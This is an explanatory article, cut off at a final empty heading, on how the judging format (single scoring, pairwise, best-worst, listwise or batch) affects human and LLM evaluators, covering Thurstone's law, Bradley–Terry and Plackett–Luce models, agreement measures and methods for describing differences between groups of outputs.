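# Judging outputs in pairs or in sets: how the format affects human and LLM evaluators

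## Judgment formats and what makes a judgment reliable

Teachers grade essays, search companies rate web pages, and AI developers compare chatbot answers. Each of these tasks needs a judgment format, which sets how many items the judge sees at once and what kind of answer the judge gives. The judge may be a person or a language model. Formats matter because the quality of an essay can't be measured directly. The evidence consists of what judges report, which depends partly on how they are asked.

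A judge can evaluate four summaries of the same report (A, B, C and D) in several ways. In single scoring, which papers also call pointwise or absolute scoring, the judge reads A alone and gives it a mark, such as 7 out of 10. The same judge or someone else scores the others separately. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads A and B together and says which is better, sometimes with the option to call a tie. In the remaining formats, the judge sees all four summaries together and either names the best, names the best and the worst (best-worst choice), puts all four in order (listwise ranking), or gives each its own mark (batch grading).

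These answers differ in how much they reveal about the order of the summaries. Four summaries make six pairs. A pairwise comparison settles one of them, and naming the best summary settles three. If the judge names A as best and D as worst, those two short answers settle five pairs, leaving only the order of B and C open. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) list this efficiency among the method's advantages in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*. A full ranking settles all six pairs, though the judge may be guessing on some of them. Scores also settle all six, except where two summaries get the same score. They also show whether any of the four is good, which a comparison can't do because it produces a best summary even when all four are bad.

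### Items in view and the answer asked for

The word "format" runs together two things that can vary separately.

| Items in view | A score or verdict for each | A choice | A full order |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | single scoring | – | – |
| Two | two scores side by side | pairwise comparison | same as pairwise comparison |
| Three or more | batch grading | choice of the best, best-worst choice | listwise ranking |

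Everything in the bottom row is a set-level judgment. So is a group comparison, in which the evaluator judges which of two whole collections of outputs is better, or how they differ.

Batch grading is the easiest of these formats to misunderstand, because it changes what the judge sees without asking for any comparison. A teacher marking thirty scripts may intend to mark each on its merits and still mark the tenth in the light of the first nine. Developers who use language models as graders often put many items into one prompt to save money and ask for one verdict on each. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, point out that this practice relies on the rarely stated assumption that the verdict on an item depends on that item and not on its neighbours or its place in the list. Nothing in the model enforces this assumption, and by the time it writes its twelfth verdict in a batch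 of 25, it has already read the other 24 items and written eleven verdicts.

In practice, researchers have lost track of the distinction. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) used batch grading to collect human marks for machine-written summaries of 100 news articles. Each judge saw an article with five summaries at once, including a reference summary as a common point of comparison, and marked every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance. Other researchers then used the marks to check whether language models judge as people do. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) found that these researchers showed the models one or two summaries, in some cases with a scale of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. When a model then disagrees with the human judges, it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from the judge and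 how much from the format.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a large language model used to score, compare or rank outputs, usually texts written by another model. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents the process as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidates and R is the result. It classifies the input by the number of candidates (one, two, or more) and separately classifies the result as scores, a ranking or a selection. The table above also separates input from result.

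Judges receive their instructions in ordinary prose. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt for single scoring, in which the judge explains its reasoning and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In its sample prompt for pairwise comparison, the judge chooses the better of two responses, considering helpfulness, accuracy and, instead of clarity, depth of explanation. An evaluator who switched from one prompt to the other would change the criteria along with the format, and could easily attribute any difference in the results to the format alone.

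Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish three uses for LLM judges: evaluating a system's outputs, improving models by turning verdicts into feedback or rewards during training, and making data, such as by labelling texts in place of people. Developers usually choose them for their speed and low cost. A mistaken verdict distorts the score when it is used in an evaluation, and affects what the next model learns when it is used in training.

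### Why two looks at the same item differ

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers rate words and phrases on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They showed 180 of the terms to the same worker twice, a few minutes to a few days apart. In 37% of these cases the second rating differed from the first, by 1.27 points on average.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this kind of variation. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he proposed that every look at a specimen, such as a sample of handwriting, produces an impression of its excellence, and that this impression varies from one look to the next. The most frequent impression marks the specimen's place on the scale. Thurstone called the standard deviation of the impressions around that place the discriminal dispersion. It is large for an ambiguous specimen and small for a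 clear one. In later vocabulary, the specimen's place on the scale is its latent quality, an unobserved value that a statistical model infers from judgments, and the difference between one impression and that value is random error.

A judge who compares A with B gets one impression of each and prefers the higher. Thurstone's law works backwards from the share of wins to the distance between the two items:

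S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the scale values, σ₁ and σ₂ are the dispersions, and r is the correlation between the two errors in one judgment. The term x₁₂ is the share of wins converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so that 50% gives 0 and 84% gives about 1. If both dispersions are equal and r is zero, a summary that wins 76% of its comparisons with another lies one dispersion above it. The distance can be measured only because the judge is inconsistent. If A won every time, we would know that A is better but not by how much. The Bradley–Terry model for pairs and the Plackett–Luce model for rankings also infer latent quality from choices.

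The correlation r reflects how seeing two items together affects the judge's errors. Thurstone observed that a judge in a generous mood sees both specimens as a little better than usual, so the two errors rise together and partly cancel when the judge compares them. With r at 0.5, the same gap of one dispersion would produce 84% wins, instead of 76% when r is zero. Errors in single scores given on different days may not cancel this way, because the judge's mood may have changed. Contrast can make r negative, because an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it seem worse. At −0.5, the share of wins falls to 72%. Thurstone thought contrast was slight for complex things such as handwriting and children's drawings, and proposed setting r to zero for them, but he offered this as a conjecture to be tested.

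### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far judgments repeat when the judge, the occasion or the arrangement changes. A statement such as "the judge has a reliability of 0.9" is therefore incomplete unless we know what changed. Having two teachers mark the same essay tests agreement between judges, and having one teacher mark it again a month later tests consistency over time. If a developer sets an LLM judge to pick its most probable next word every time, the same prompt will produce practically the same verdict, but a slightly different instruction might still change it. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, therefore recommends varying the wording to test whether the judge's decisions depend on it. Repeated runs of one prompt only measure the randomness in text generation.

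As a working definition, validity is how far judgments track the quality they are meant to measure. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, notes that no definition has satisfied all sides of the debate, and quotes the one in the American testing profession's *Standards*, which ties validity to the evidence and theory behind a particular interpretation of the scores. On that view, the same score can be valid as a measure of a summary's grammar and invalid as a measure of its accuracy.

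Thurstone's method cannot ensure validity by itself. *Three Psychophysical Laws* explains that his law uses proportions of similar judgments, with no objective standard for calling any of them correct. If every judge prefers the longest of the four water summaries, the method assigns it the highest latent quality, even if it has the lead levels wrong.

Imagine a judge who marks by length and nothing else. Next month the marks will be the same, so the judge is perfectly reliable, and wrong. More judgments from this judge will not help. Averaging over n independent looks divides random error by the square root of n, but an error that points the same way every time survives any amount of averaging. Chehbouni and colleagues put the division this way: random error is a matter of reliability and systematic error a matter of validity. (Position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of where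 it appears, is a systematic error of this kind.)

An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts and still miss changes that matter. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than the evidence allowed, and then edited the claims. Some edits were harmless, such as a new format or a different order of clauses. Others changed the claim, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. Human annotators decided which edits changed the claim. With cut-offs set so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits, the seven kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits on average, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The judges were mostly small or inexpensive models, and the best of them noticed 56% of the real changes, so stronger models may well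 do better. The usual test, which makes only harmless edits, would not have revealed the problem in any of the seven.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same answer, but judges can also agree by chance. If two people each accept half of a set of summaries and reject the rest, chance alone would produce 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the two people agree on 80% of the summaries, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. If both instead accept 90% of the summaries, chance alone would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of about −0.1, slightly worse than chance.

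Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement among more than two judges. Chen and colleagues' three annotators had a raw agreement of 0.852 and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.776, which implies chance agreement of about a third, as expected with three possible answers. Krippendorff's alpha can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

One group of judges can agree more than another and still be less accurate. In *SummEval*, the crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49, while the experts reached only 0.41 in their first round. But the two groups' average marks were almost uncorrelated, and in the examples that Fabbri and colleagues inspected by hand, the experts caught repeated phrases and factual errors that the crowd missed or put under the wrong heading. The experts' alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round, but in that round they revisited their disagreements and could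 see one another's marks, so the figure doesn't measure agreement between independent judges.

For scores and rankings, evaluators mostly use rank correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 to 1 (the same order). If one judge ranks the summaries A, B, C, D and another B, A, C, D, Spearman's version gives 0.8. Kendall's version subtracts the one pair in reversed order from the five in the same order and divides by the total of six, giving 0.67. Neither version is affected if one judge marks more strictly throughout. Rank correlation is evidence of reliability when it compares two judges, and of validity when it compares a judge with an outside standard. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used it for validity, with how often real candidates had answered each exam question correctly as the standard. Single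 ratings of difficulty by the model Claude Opus 5 correlated with that standard at 0.443 on American medical licensing questions. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) lists accuracy, Cohen's kappa and Spearman's correlation as its measures of whether an LLM judge's verdicts are valid.

Split-half reliability applies to results that pool many judgments. Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the twenty ratings for each of 3,207 terms into two halves, computed a score for every term from each half, and correlated the two sets of scores. The correlation averaged 0.95 over 100 such splits, so the mean of ten ratings was fairly stable even though individual workers had changed 37% of their repeated ratings on the same scale. Researchers who build scales from pairwise comparisons also use split halves, along with scale separation reliability, which uses a fitted model to estimate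 how much of the spread in scores is not error. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies describe both measures as widespread.

A coefficient of this sort also depends on how much the items differ in quality. Zhu had the model Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-line checklists and computed KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. KR-20 was 0.52 both for the model's verdicts and for the error-free verdicts, which were known from how the answers had been constructed. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at just under 5%, the coefficient rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the answers varied more in quality. Likewise, if the four water summaries are all about equally good, two careful judges will often order them differently. Replacing one summary with gibberish would probably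 raise the judges' rank correlation without making either judge more careful.

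## Deciding whether the question is about single outputs or whole groups

Before choosing a format, an evaluator has to decide whether the question is about a single output or a group of outputs. A teacher deciding whether an essay passes needs to judge that essay. A company choosing between two chatbots needs to know how each will perform over millions of future answers. It may also care about properties that no single answer can show, such as whether a chatbot writes the same bedtime story for every child who asks.

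| What the evaluator measures | Example | What a judge must see |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of one output | Is this summary accurate? | that summary |
| Average quality of a system | Does X write better summaries than Y? | many outputs, singly or in pairs |
| A property of the group | Does X repeat itself? | several outputs from X together |

A failure rate describes a group, but it belongs in the middle row because a judge can check each summary for errors on its own and someone can count the failures afterwards. Repetition across summaries is different, because a judge can find it only by comparing them.

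### What pairs of single outputs cannot show

Suppose system X answers every request for a bedtime story with the same excellent story, while system Y writes a new and equally good one each time. A judge who compares one story from each system will prefer X about half the time. Scoring each story separately will also give the two systems equal scores. More comparisons won't change this, because none of them includes two stories from X. A person who judged fifty pairs in a row would notice the repetition but couldn't report it by picking winners, and an LLM judge that sees each pair in a new context wouldn't notice it.

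Real systems come close to this. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 (temperature controls how random the wording is). It kept answering Zeus and varied only the phrasing. Each answer was correct, so a judge who saw only one would have had no reason to object.

Whether such repetition is a fault depends on the task, so an evaluator who wants to measure variety has to decide first what should vary. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. Those who used models to generate datasets considered uniform output a serious problem, while those building complex systems for end users wanted the meaning to stay the same and only the style to vary. One researcher had received stories with many different plots, all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido, and wondered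 whether to call them similar.

People can judge variety when they see whole groups, though the layout matters. Reif and colleagues showed 47 crowd workers two sets of outputs side by side, generated from one prompt at slightly different temperatures, and asked which set was more diverse. The study compared a plain list with a graph that merged shared wording into common paths. Among the 36 workers who completed both conditions, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher with the graph. Another 40 people saw 20 outputs from each of two hidden prompts and answered detailed questions, such as which prompt had produced a given sentence. Their accuracy was 10 points higher with the list. The diversity result needs caution because the researchers treated the higher-temperature set as the more diverse one, and the Zeus example shows that a higher temperature doesn't always increase variety.

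### Win rate against mean score

Even when average quality is the target, it can be defined by win rate or by mean score. Suppose systems X and Y answer the same ten prompts. X beats Y by one point on six and loses by three points on the other four. X wins 60% of the pairs, but it gains 6 points and loses 12, so its mean score is 0.6 points lower than Y's. The two measures disagree because the win rate ignores the size of each gap.

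Either answer can be right, depending on what the three-point losses are. If they are slightly dull jokes, a company may prefer the system that users like better most of the time, but if they are wrong drug doses, it should avoid X. The mean is also reliable only if the scores are, and grades given in batches have a bias that affects comparisons between group averages.

*Better than Average* (2021) criticises averages for ignoring which system did better on each test item, and recommends the Bradley–Terry model instead. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) explains that with only two systems, a system's Bradley–Terry strength is the share of items it wins. For X, that would be 60%. The same work found that means and Bradley–Terry often ranked competing systems differently, and it recommends reporting both.

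In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared global scores, such as accuracy over a whole test set, with Bradley–Terry rankings of the same models to see when the two diverge. They used no judge. In each pair, the model whose output was closer to the reference answer won, so any disagreement between the scores and the rankings came from how the results were combined.

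On a test that sorts reviews into five levels of sentiment, the Bradley–Terry ranking of eight models had a rank correlation of 0.90 with accuracy. On a test for toxic comments, with nine models, the correlation was −0.23, and the least accurate model, XGBoost, ranked first. XGBoost gave every comment a toxicity score of exactly 0 or 1. If it correctly scored a comment 1, it beat a model that had answered 0.97 by only 0.03, yet that win counted as much as a loss by almost a full point when it was wrong. After the researchers rounded every model's answers to 0 or 1, the correlation rose to 0.93, although 88% of the comparisons were then ties.

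The same thing can happen with text. Levtsov and Ustalov took six methods that rewrite a passage to reverse its emotional tone, and made a damaged copy of each by adding long random strings to 5% of its outputs. By edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn an output into the reference text, the damaged copy of a method called MICE did worse than all six undamaged methods. In the Bradley–Terry ranking, the damaged copy still ranked above three of them.

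Levtsov and Ustalov recommend global scores where a clear measure of quality exists, and pairwise comparisons where quality is hard to define, as in open-ended writing. They suggest handling rare, extreme errors by filtering them out or using several measures. Filtering would hide the failures that matter most in a medical chatbot, so its evaluator would do better to count them separately.

### What an average of ratings assumes

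The usual way to compare text generators is to have people rate individual outputs, often from 1 to 5, and rank the systems by average rating. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, argue that this average can misrepresent what the raters prefer. They treat each system as a lottery over all the texts it might produce. Averaging the ratings then estimates the lottery's expected utility, the average benefit to a reader. That average reflects a reader's preferences between systems only if those preferences obey the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

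One of these axioms, independence, requires that a preference for X over Y hold when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give the example of two chatbots that never produce offensive text. If a small share of offensive output were mixed into both, a company might be unable to use either and so be indifferent between them, although one would still have the higher expected utility.

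Coarse rating scales can also reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a rater feels quality on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and rounds up to a whole number. Every text from system X is worth 3.0 and gets a 3. Half the texts from system Y are worth 2.1 and half 3.1, so they get 3s and 4s. X is better on average, by 3.0 to 2.6, but Y has the higher mean rating, by 3.5 to 3. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that such reversals can happen, but with this kind of rounding, only when the true averages are less than a point apart. New systems often improve on old ones by less than that.

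Averaging scores across people also assumes that they use the scale in the same way. Suppose three raters use only the top of a 100-point scale and each score X 5 points above Y, while a fourth uses the whole scale and scores Y 20 points above X. The mean favours Y, although three of the four raters prefer X. For the average to be meaningful, raters must agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give them the same scores. Reference translations can provide those fixed points when people rate translations, but stories are different because there is no single best story.

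The same criticism applies to win rates, because a system that wins most pairs may still fail catastrophically on the rest. One reader may care about the number of wins and another about the worst case, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky let the judge decide how to weigh them. In their method, system-level probabilistic assessment, a person compares the systems' outputs as groups, reading several from each system and then estimating the percentage chance that one system is the better writer.

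They tested it with 90 crowd workers, who each read stories for five prompts, written by four sizes of the language model GPT-3 and by humans, without being told the source of each story. The researchers expected five results: each larger model would beat the next smaller one, humans would beat the smallest (ada), and humans would tie with the largest (davinci). Whole-system judgments produced all five results, while mean ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 produced two.

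The gap is less impressive than it looks. Both methods put the four models in the expected order, and the ratings missed two of those steps only because the differences weren't statistically significant. The count also depends on a lenient 10% significance threshold. At the more common 5%, the whole-system method's result for humans against ada would no longer be significant, and neither would the ratings' result putting davinci ahead of humans, so the count would be four to three. The expected tie between humans and davinci is also doubtful, because it rests on earlier evidence that people can't tell which text a human wrote, and they might still prefer one kind. Finally, the experiment didn't have people compare single stories in pairs, so the improvement may have come entirely from comparing, rather than from judging whole systems.

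The theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. In practice, the method is limited by how few outputs each judge sees. In a second test, with generated images, people who had seen only one image from each system were surprisingly sure which system was better, and the researchers advise showing at least four. Even five stories are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. If a system fails once in 100 stories, about 95% of judges who read five of its stories will see no failure.

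### How weak verdicts add up to a sound ranking

Suppose a judge prefers the better system's output only 55% of the time. A single verdict is then hardly better than a coin toss, but over 101 independent prompts the better system has about an 84% chance of winning the majority, and over 1,001 prompts about a 99.9% chance.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested how well pairwise verdicts rank models when the right order is known. They used five benchmarks with answer keys, covering science, mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write their own answers. They tested 10 to 27 models on each benchmark. An LLM judge without the answer key saw two answers to the same question and picked the one it judged more likely to be correct. They combined the verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry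 model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess, and compared that ranking with the models' accuracy.

With the small model gpt-oss-20b as judge, the rank correlation was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, because the judge could answer only 4.9% of them. Even there, the comparisons put only about 20% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect. With stronger judges, the two formats did about equally well on average across the benchmarks.

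These rankings held up although 58% of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones. To see how this is possible, suppose only X is right on 26% of questions, only Y is right on 16%, and both are right or both are wrong on the remaining 58%. The judge picks at random on that 58% and chooses the right answer on 80% of the others. X then wins 53% of the comparisons (29% from random picks, 20.8% where only X was right and 3.2% where only Y was right). The random picks shrink X's lead but don't reverse it, and over 1,000 questions X would come out ahead about 97% of the time.

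A consistent bias distorts the result more. If the judge favors Y's style and picks Y on 55% of the uninformative pairs, X's win rate falls to 50.1%. That nearly erases X's lead, and adding more questions doesn't restore it.

In Remeli and Hardt's data, one such preference happened to favor the more accurate models. Less accurate models were more likely to keep writing after their final answer and repeat themselves. When the researchers added such repetition to one answer in uninformative pairs, where both answers were right or both were wrong, the chance that the judge o3 picked that answer fell from 65% to 29%. Where exactly one answer was right, the repetition had no clear effect. Uninformative pairs alone were therefore enough to produce a fairly good ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.80 for all pairs. Training a model to win comparisons could break this link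 between style and accuracy, but the study didn't test that.

Accuracy is also easy to measure with win rates. An answer is either right or wrong, so every real win is worth the same, and the conflict in the ten-prompt example can't arise. Good results on these benchmarks are weaker evidence for tasks such as medical advice, where some errors are far worse than others.

### Asking how two groups differ

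An evaluator can also describe how two groups differ instead of picking a winner. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, built a two-step system for this. A language model read five texts from each group and proposed descriptions, such as "is more positive". A second model, the verifier, checked each description on 400 random pairs with one text from each group, and the system kept the descriptions that best separated the groups. In 76% of 54 tasks where people had already described the difference, one of the system's top five descriptions matched or came close to a human one. With a smaller model and no verifier or special training, this happened in 7% of tasks.

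*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to chatbots. GPT-4o read batches of five prompts with both chatbots' answers and proposed traits on which they differed, such as whether the tone was formal or friendly. Two LLM judges then scored new pairs of answers on each trait. In comparisons of Llama 3 with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the scores identified which model had written which answer 80% of the time, against 72% for a list of traits drawn up in advance. The scores were worse at predicting which answer users preferred, with an accuracy of only about 61%, roughly the same as the prepared list.

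Dunlap and colleagues also compared the method's findings with those of 200 people who had each read human and ChatGPT answers to 100 to 200 questions. The method found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT may invent facts and that humans go off topic.

A true description may apply to very few outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared a model with a version trained on risky financial advice. It measured how often a description applied to either model's answer and, when it did, how often it pointed to the right model. The description "gives harmful advice" pointed to the right model every time but applied to only 3.4% of 500 new prompts. If the score were right verdicts minus wrong ones, this description would tie with one that applied to every prompt and was right 51.7% of the time. An evaluator concerned with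 safety would want to know about the harmful advice but could probably ignore the other description.

When two groups are compared on many traits, some traits will seem to separate them by chance. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) guards against this with a blind test. One model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes the difference. Another sees new answers one at a time, without knowing their source, and scores how well each fits the description. A statistical correction limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. When the researchers gave a model one of 36 hidden personas, the method found it in all four runs for each persona. When they examined a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 descriptions passed the test on prompts about personality and values. On prompts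 that asked for factual completions, about 10 of 50 passed, mostly because the altered model left blanks or made mistakes.

The choice of prompts limits all these methods. Kempf and colleagues also examined a model trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of the two methods they tried detected this assumption, because it almost never showed in the model's answers.

Verification is also limited because, in all four studies, the judge checks a description against only one or two outputs at a time. Zhong and colleagues stopped their model from writing the word "group" so that it would describe individual texts. A judge can confirm this way that X's stories mention a lighthouse more often than Y's. To confirm that X's stories are less varied, it would have to see several stories from each system at once.

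## Turning choices and rankings into scores

Counting is the simplest way to turn judges' choices and rankings into a score for each item. In *SemEval-2024 Task 1* (2024), a competition on measuring how close two sentences are in meaning, annotators made best-worst choices. Simple arithmetic on the "best" and "worst" counts can turn these choices into scores. Split-half reliability ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 across the datasets.

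Win counts can mislead when items face different opponents, because a summary that beat three weak rivals gets the same count as one that beat three strong ones. A statistical model can correct for this by representing each item's latent quality as a strength and specifying how probable each judgment is for any set of strengths. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the actual judgments most probable.

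### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that item i beats item j:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Here wᵢ and wⱼ, both positive, are the strengths of the two items. If summaries A, B, C and D have strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, A beats B with probability 4/7 (57%) and D with probability 4/5 (80%). The calculation also works in reverse. If A wins 30 of 40 comparisons with B and there are no other data, the best estimate is that A is three times as strong as B.

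Statisticians often replace w with its natural logarithm, θ, because the probability then depends only on the difference between two numbers:

P(i beats j) = logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The Bradley–Terry model is close to Thurstone's. In *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models*, Vojnović and Yun (2017) explain that the Bradley–Terry formula follows if the judge's impressions vary according to a double-exponential distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. The two models make similar predictions for pairs.

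The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on:

P(ranking) = w₁/(w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) × w₂/(w₂ + … + wₖ) × … × wₖ₋₁/(wₖ₋₁ + wₖ)

Here k is the number of items, w₁ is the strength of the item in first place, w₂ that of the item in second place, and so on. For the order A, B, C, D, the judge picks A from all four with probability 4/10, B from the remaining three with probability 3/6, and C over D with probability 2/3. The ranking therefore has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.133. With two items, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. It assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the odds of choosing one item over another don't depend on which other items are in the set. Real judges can violate this assumption.

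### Why implied pairs are not separate evidence

The ranking A, B, C, D implies a winner for each of the six pairs. If the six pairs were compared independently, the probability of getting exactly those winners would be 4/7 × 4/6 × 4/5 × 3/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.091, below 0.133. The figures differ because six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, while four items have only 24 rankings. The other 40 outcomes contain a preference cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. With these strengths, the independent calculation assigns 51% of the probability to those 40 outcomes, which a judge who ranks the items can't produce.

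The implied pairs also share their errors. If a judge happens to overrate A, A moves up against B, C and D at once. In separate comparisons, the judge would look at A three times, and the errors would partly cancel.

Treating the pairs implied by a ranking as separate evidence makes the error bars too narrow. When the items are equally good, the usual formula for independent pairs understates the variance of the estimated strengths by a factor of (k + 1)/3 for rankings of k items. An interval labelled 95% then contains the true strength only about 87% of the time with four items and about 69% with ten. Collecting more rankings doesn't fix this, because the real error and the reported error shrink at the same rate.

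Breaking rankings into all their pairs, and treating the pairs as independent, can still give good estimates of the items' strengths. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) proved in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* that these estimates are close to the best possible when each judge completely ranks a random subset of the items. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports a similar result for complete rankings of a set, but notes that partial rankings can lead to inconsistent estimates, which stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects. *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) attributes this problem to the method ignoring correlations between pairs.

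Counting only the pairs that best-worst choices settle can make an item look stronger than it is. If B has a strength of 3 and D has a strength of 1, B should beat D three times as often as it loses. Among the settled pairs, B wins about 3.35 times as often as it loses, because the order of B and D stays unsettled only when they take the two middle places, and D beats B more often than usual in those cases.

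*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) describes a safe way to use implied pairs. The method compares an item of known rank with every item below it and gives those comparisons equal weight. Naming only the best item fits this rule, since the winner ranks above all the others. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model directly to complete rankings avoids the problem.

### How much an answer can convey

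Information theory puts a ceiling on what an answer can convey. The ceiling, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers, so each additional bit doubles that number. For four items, the ceilings are as follows:

| Answer | Possible answers | Ceiling in bits | Pairs settled | Equivalent number of separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner of one pair | 2 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
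| Best of four | 4 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Best and worst of four | 12 | 3.6 | 5 | 3.6 |
| Full ranking of four | 24 | 4.6 | 6 | 3.8 |

The last column measures how useful each answer is for estimating strengths under the Plackett–Luce model when the items are nearly equal. A full ranking gives the order of six pairs, but because those results depend on each other, it is only as informative as 3.8 separate comparisons. The ceilings in bits reflect the same dependence, since six separate comparisons could convey up to 6 bits but a ranking only 4.6.

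An answer conveys the most information it can only if all possible answers were equally likely beforehand and the judge makes no mistakes. If the evaluator already expects A to beat B with 90% probability, even a perfect judge conveys only 0.47 bits on average. Errors reduce the information more. When either item is equally likely to be better, a judge who is right 75% of the time conveys 0.19 bits per comparison, and one who is right 55% of the time, as on a near-tie, conveys 0.007 bits. In a full ranking, guesses on near-ties look the same in the data as confident decisions.

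Fatigue adds to the errors. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, note that people can compare only a few items at a time, and cite advice to show no more than seven options. A ranking of ten items can carry at most 21.8 bits of information, but a tired judge who orders the lower half at random gives no information about the order of those items.

### When rankings are better than pairs

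Hajek, Oh and Xu calculated a lower limit on the squared error of the estimated strengths. For a fixed number of items read, it is proportional to

1 / (1 − Hₖ/k), where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k

This factor is 4 for pairs and 2.09 for rankings of four, and it approaches 1 for very long rankings. A judge who reads four summaries could compare two separate pairs or rank all four. By this measure, the ranking provides as much information as 3.8 pairs, nearly twice as much as the two comparisons, for the same amount of reading.

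In a simulation with 1,024 items, Hajek and colleagues cut complete rankings into smaller and smaller sets while keeping the number of items read the same. Going from complete rankings to pairs multiplied the squared error by about 4 when all items were equally strong, and by about 6 when strengths varied so widely that the strongest item would beat the weakest 98% of the time.

Naming only the best item is much less useful than ranking the whole set. Vojnović and Yun found that under the Plackett–Luce model, the squared error per answer is proportional to k/(k − 1) for a set of k items, which is 2 for a pair and 1.33 for a set of four. Choosing the best of four is therefore worth 1.5 pairwise comparisons, less than the two separate comparisons the judge could have made after reading the same four summaries. Naming the worst item as well raises the value to about 3.6 comparisons, or 93% of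 the value of a full ranking, and the judge doesn't have to order the middle two.

Ranking the top items of each set also takes fewer questions than picking only a winner when an algorithm chooses each new set based on earlier answers. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that asking for the winner of a larger set doesn't reduce the order of magnitude of the number of questions needed to find the best item. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) shows the same for ranking all the items. When the judge instead ranks the top m items of each set, the number of questions falls by a factor of about m.

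These results depend on assumptions that are easy to break:

- An item's strength is the same in every set, and the judge's errors on different items are independent.
- The judge assesses each item as precisely in a long list as in a pair.
- The cost depends on how many items the judge reads, so putting them in order takes no extra effort.

The second assumption is probably the weakest. For sets of four nearly equal items, the advantage of rankings disappears if the standard deviation of the judge's errors is about 38% larger than in pairs. Shah and colleagues expect errors to grow with the number of items, but their theory doesn't include a growth rate, so it can't be used to find the best set size.

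The value of a choice from a set also depends on how errors are distributed. If impressions vary evenly within fixed limits instead of along a bell curve, naming the best of four is worth about 2.7 pairwise comparisons under Vojnović and Yun's formulas. For larger sets, the value grows roughly with the square of the set size. An evaluator rarely knows which distribution applies, so gains calculated from a model only roughly predict the gains in a real study.

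### Scores compared with pairs

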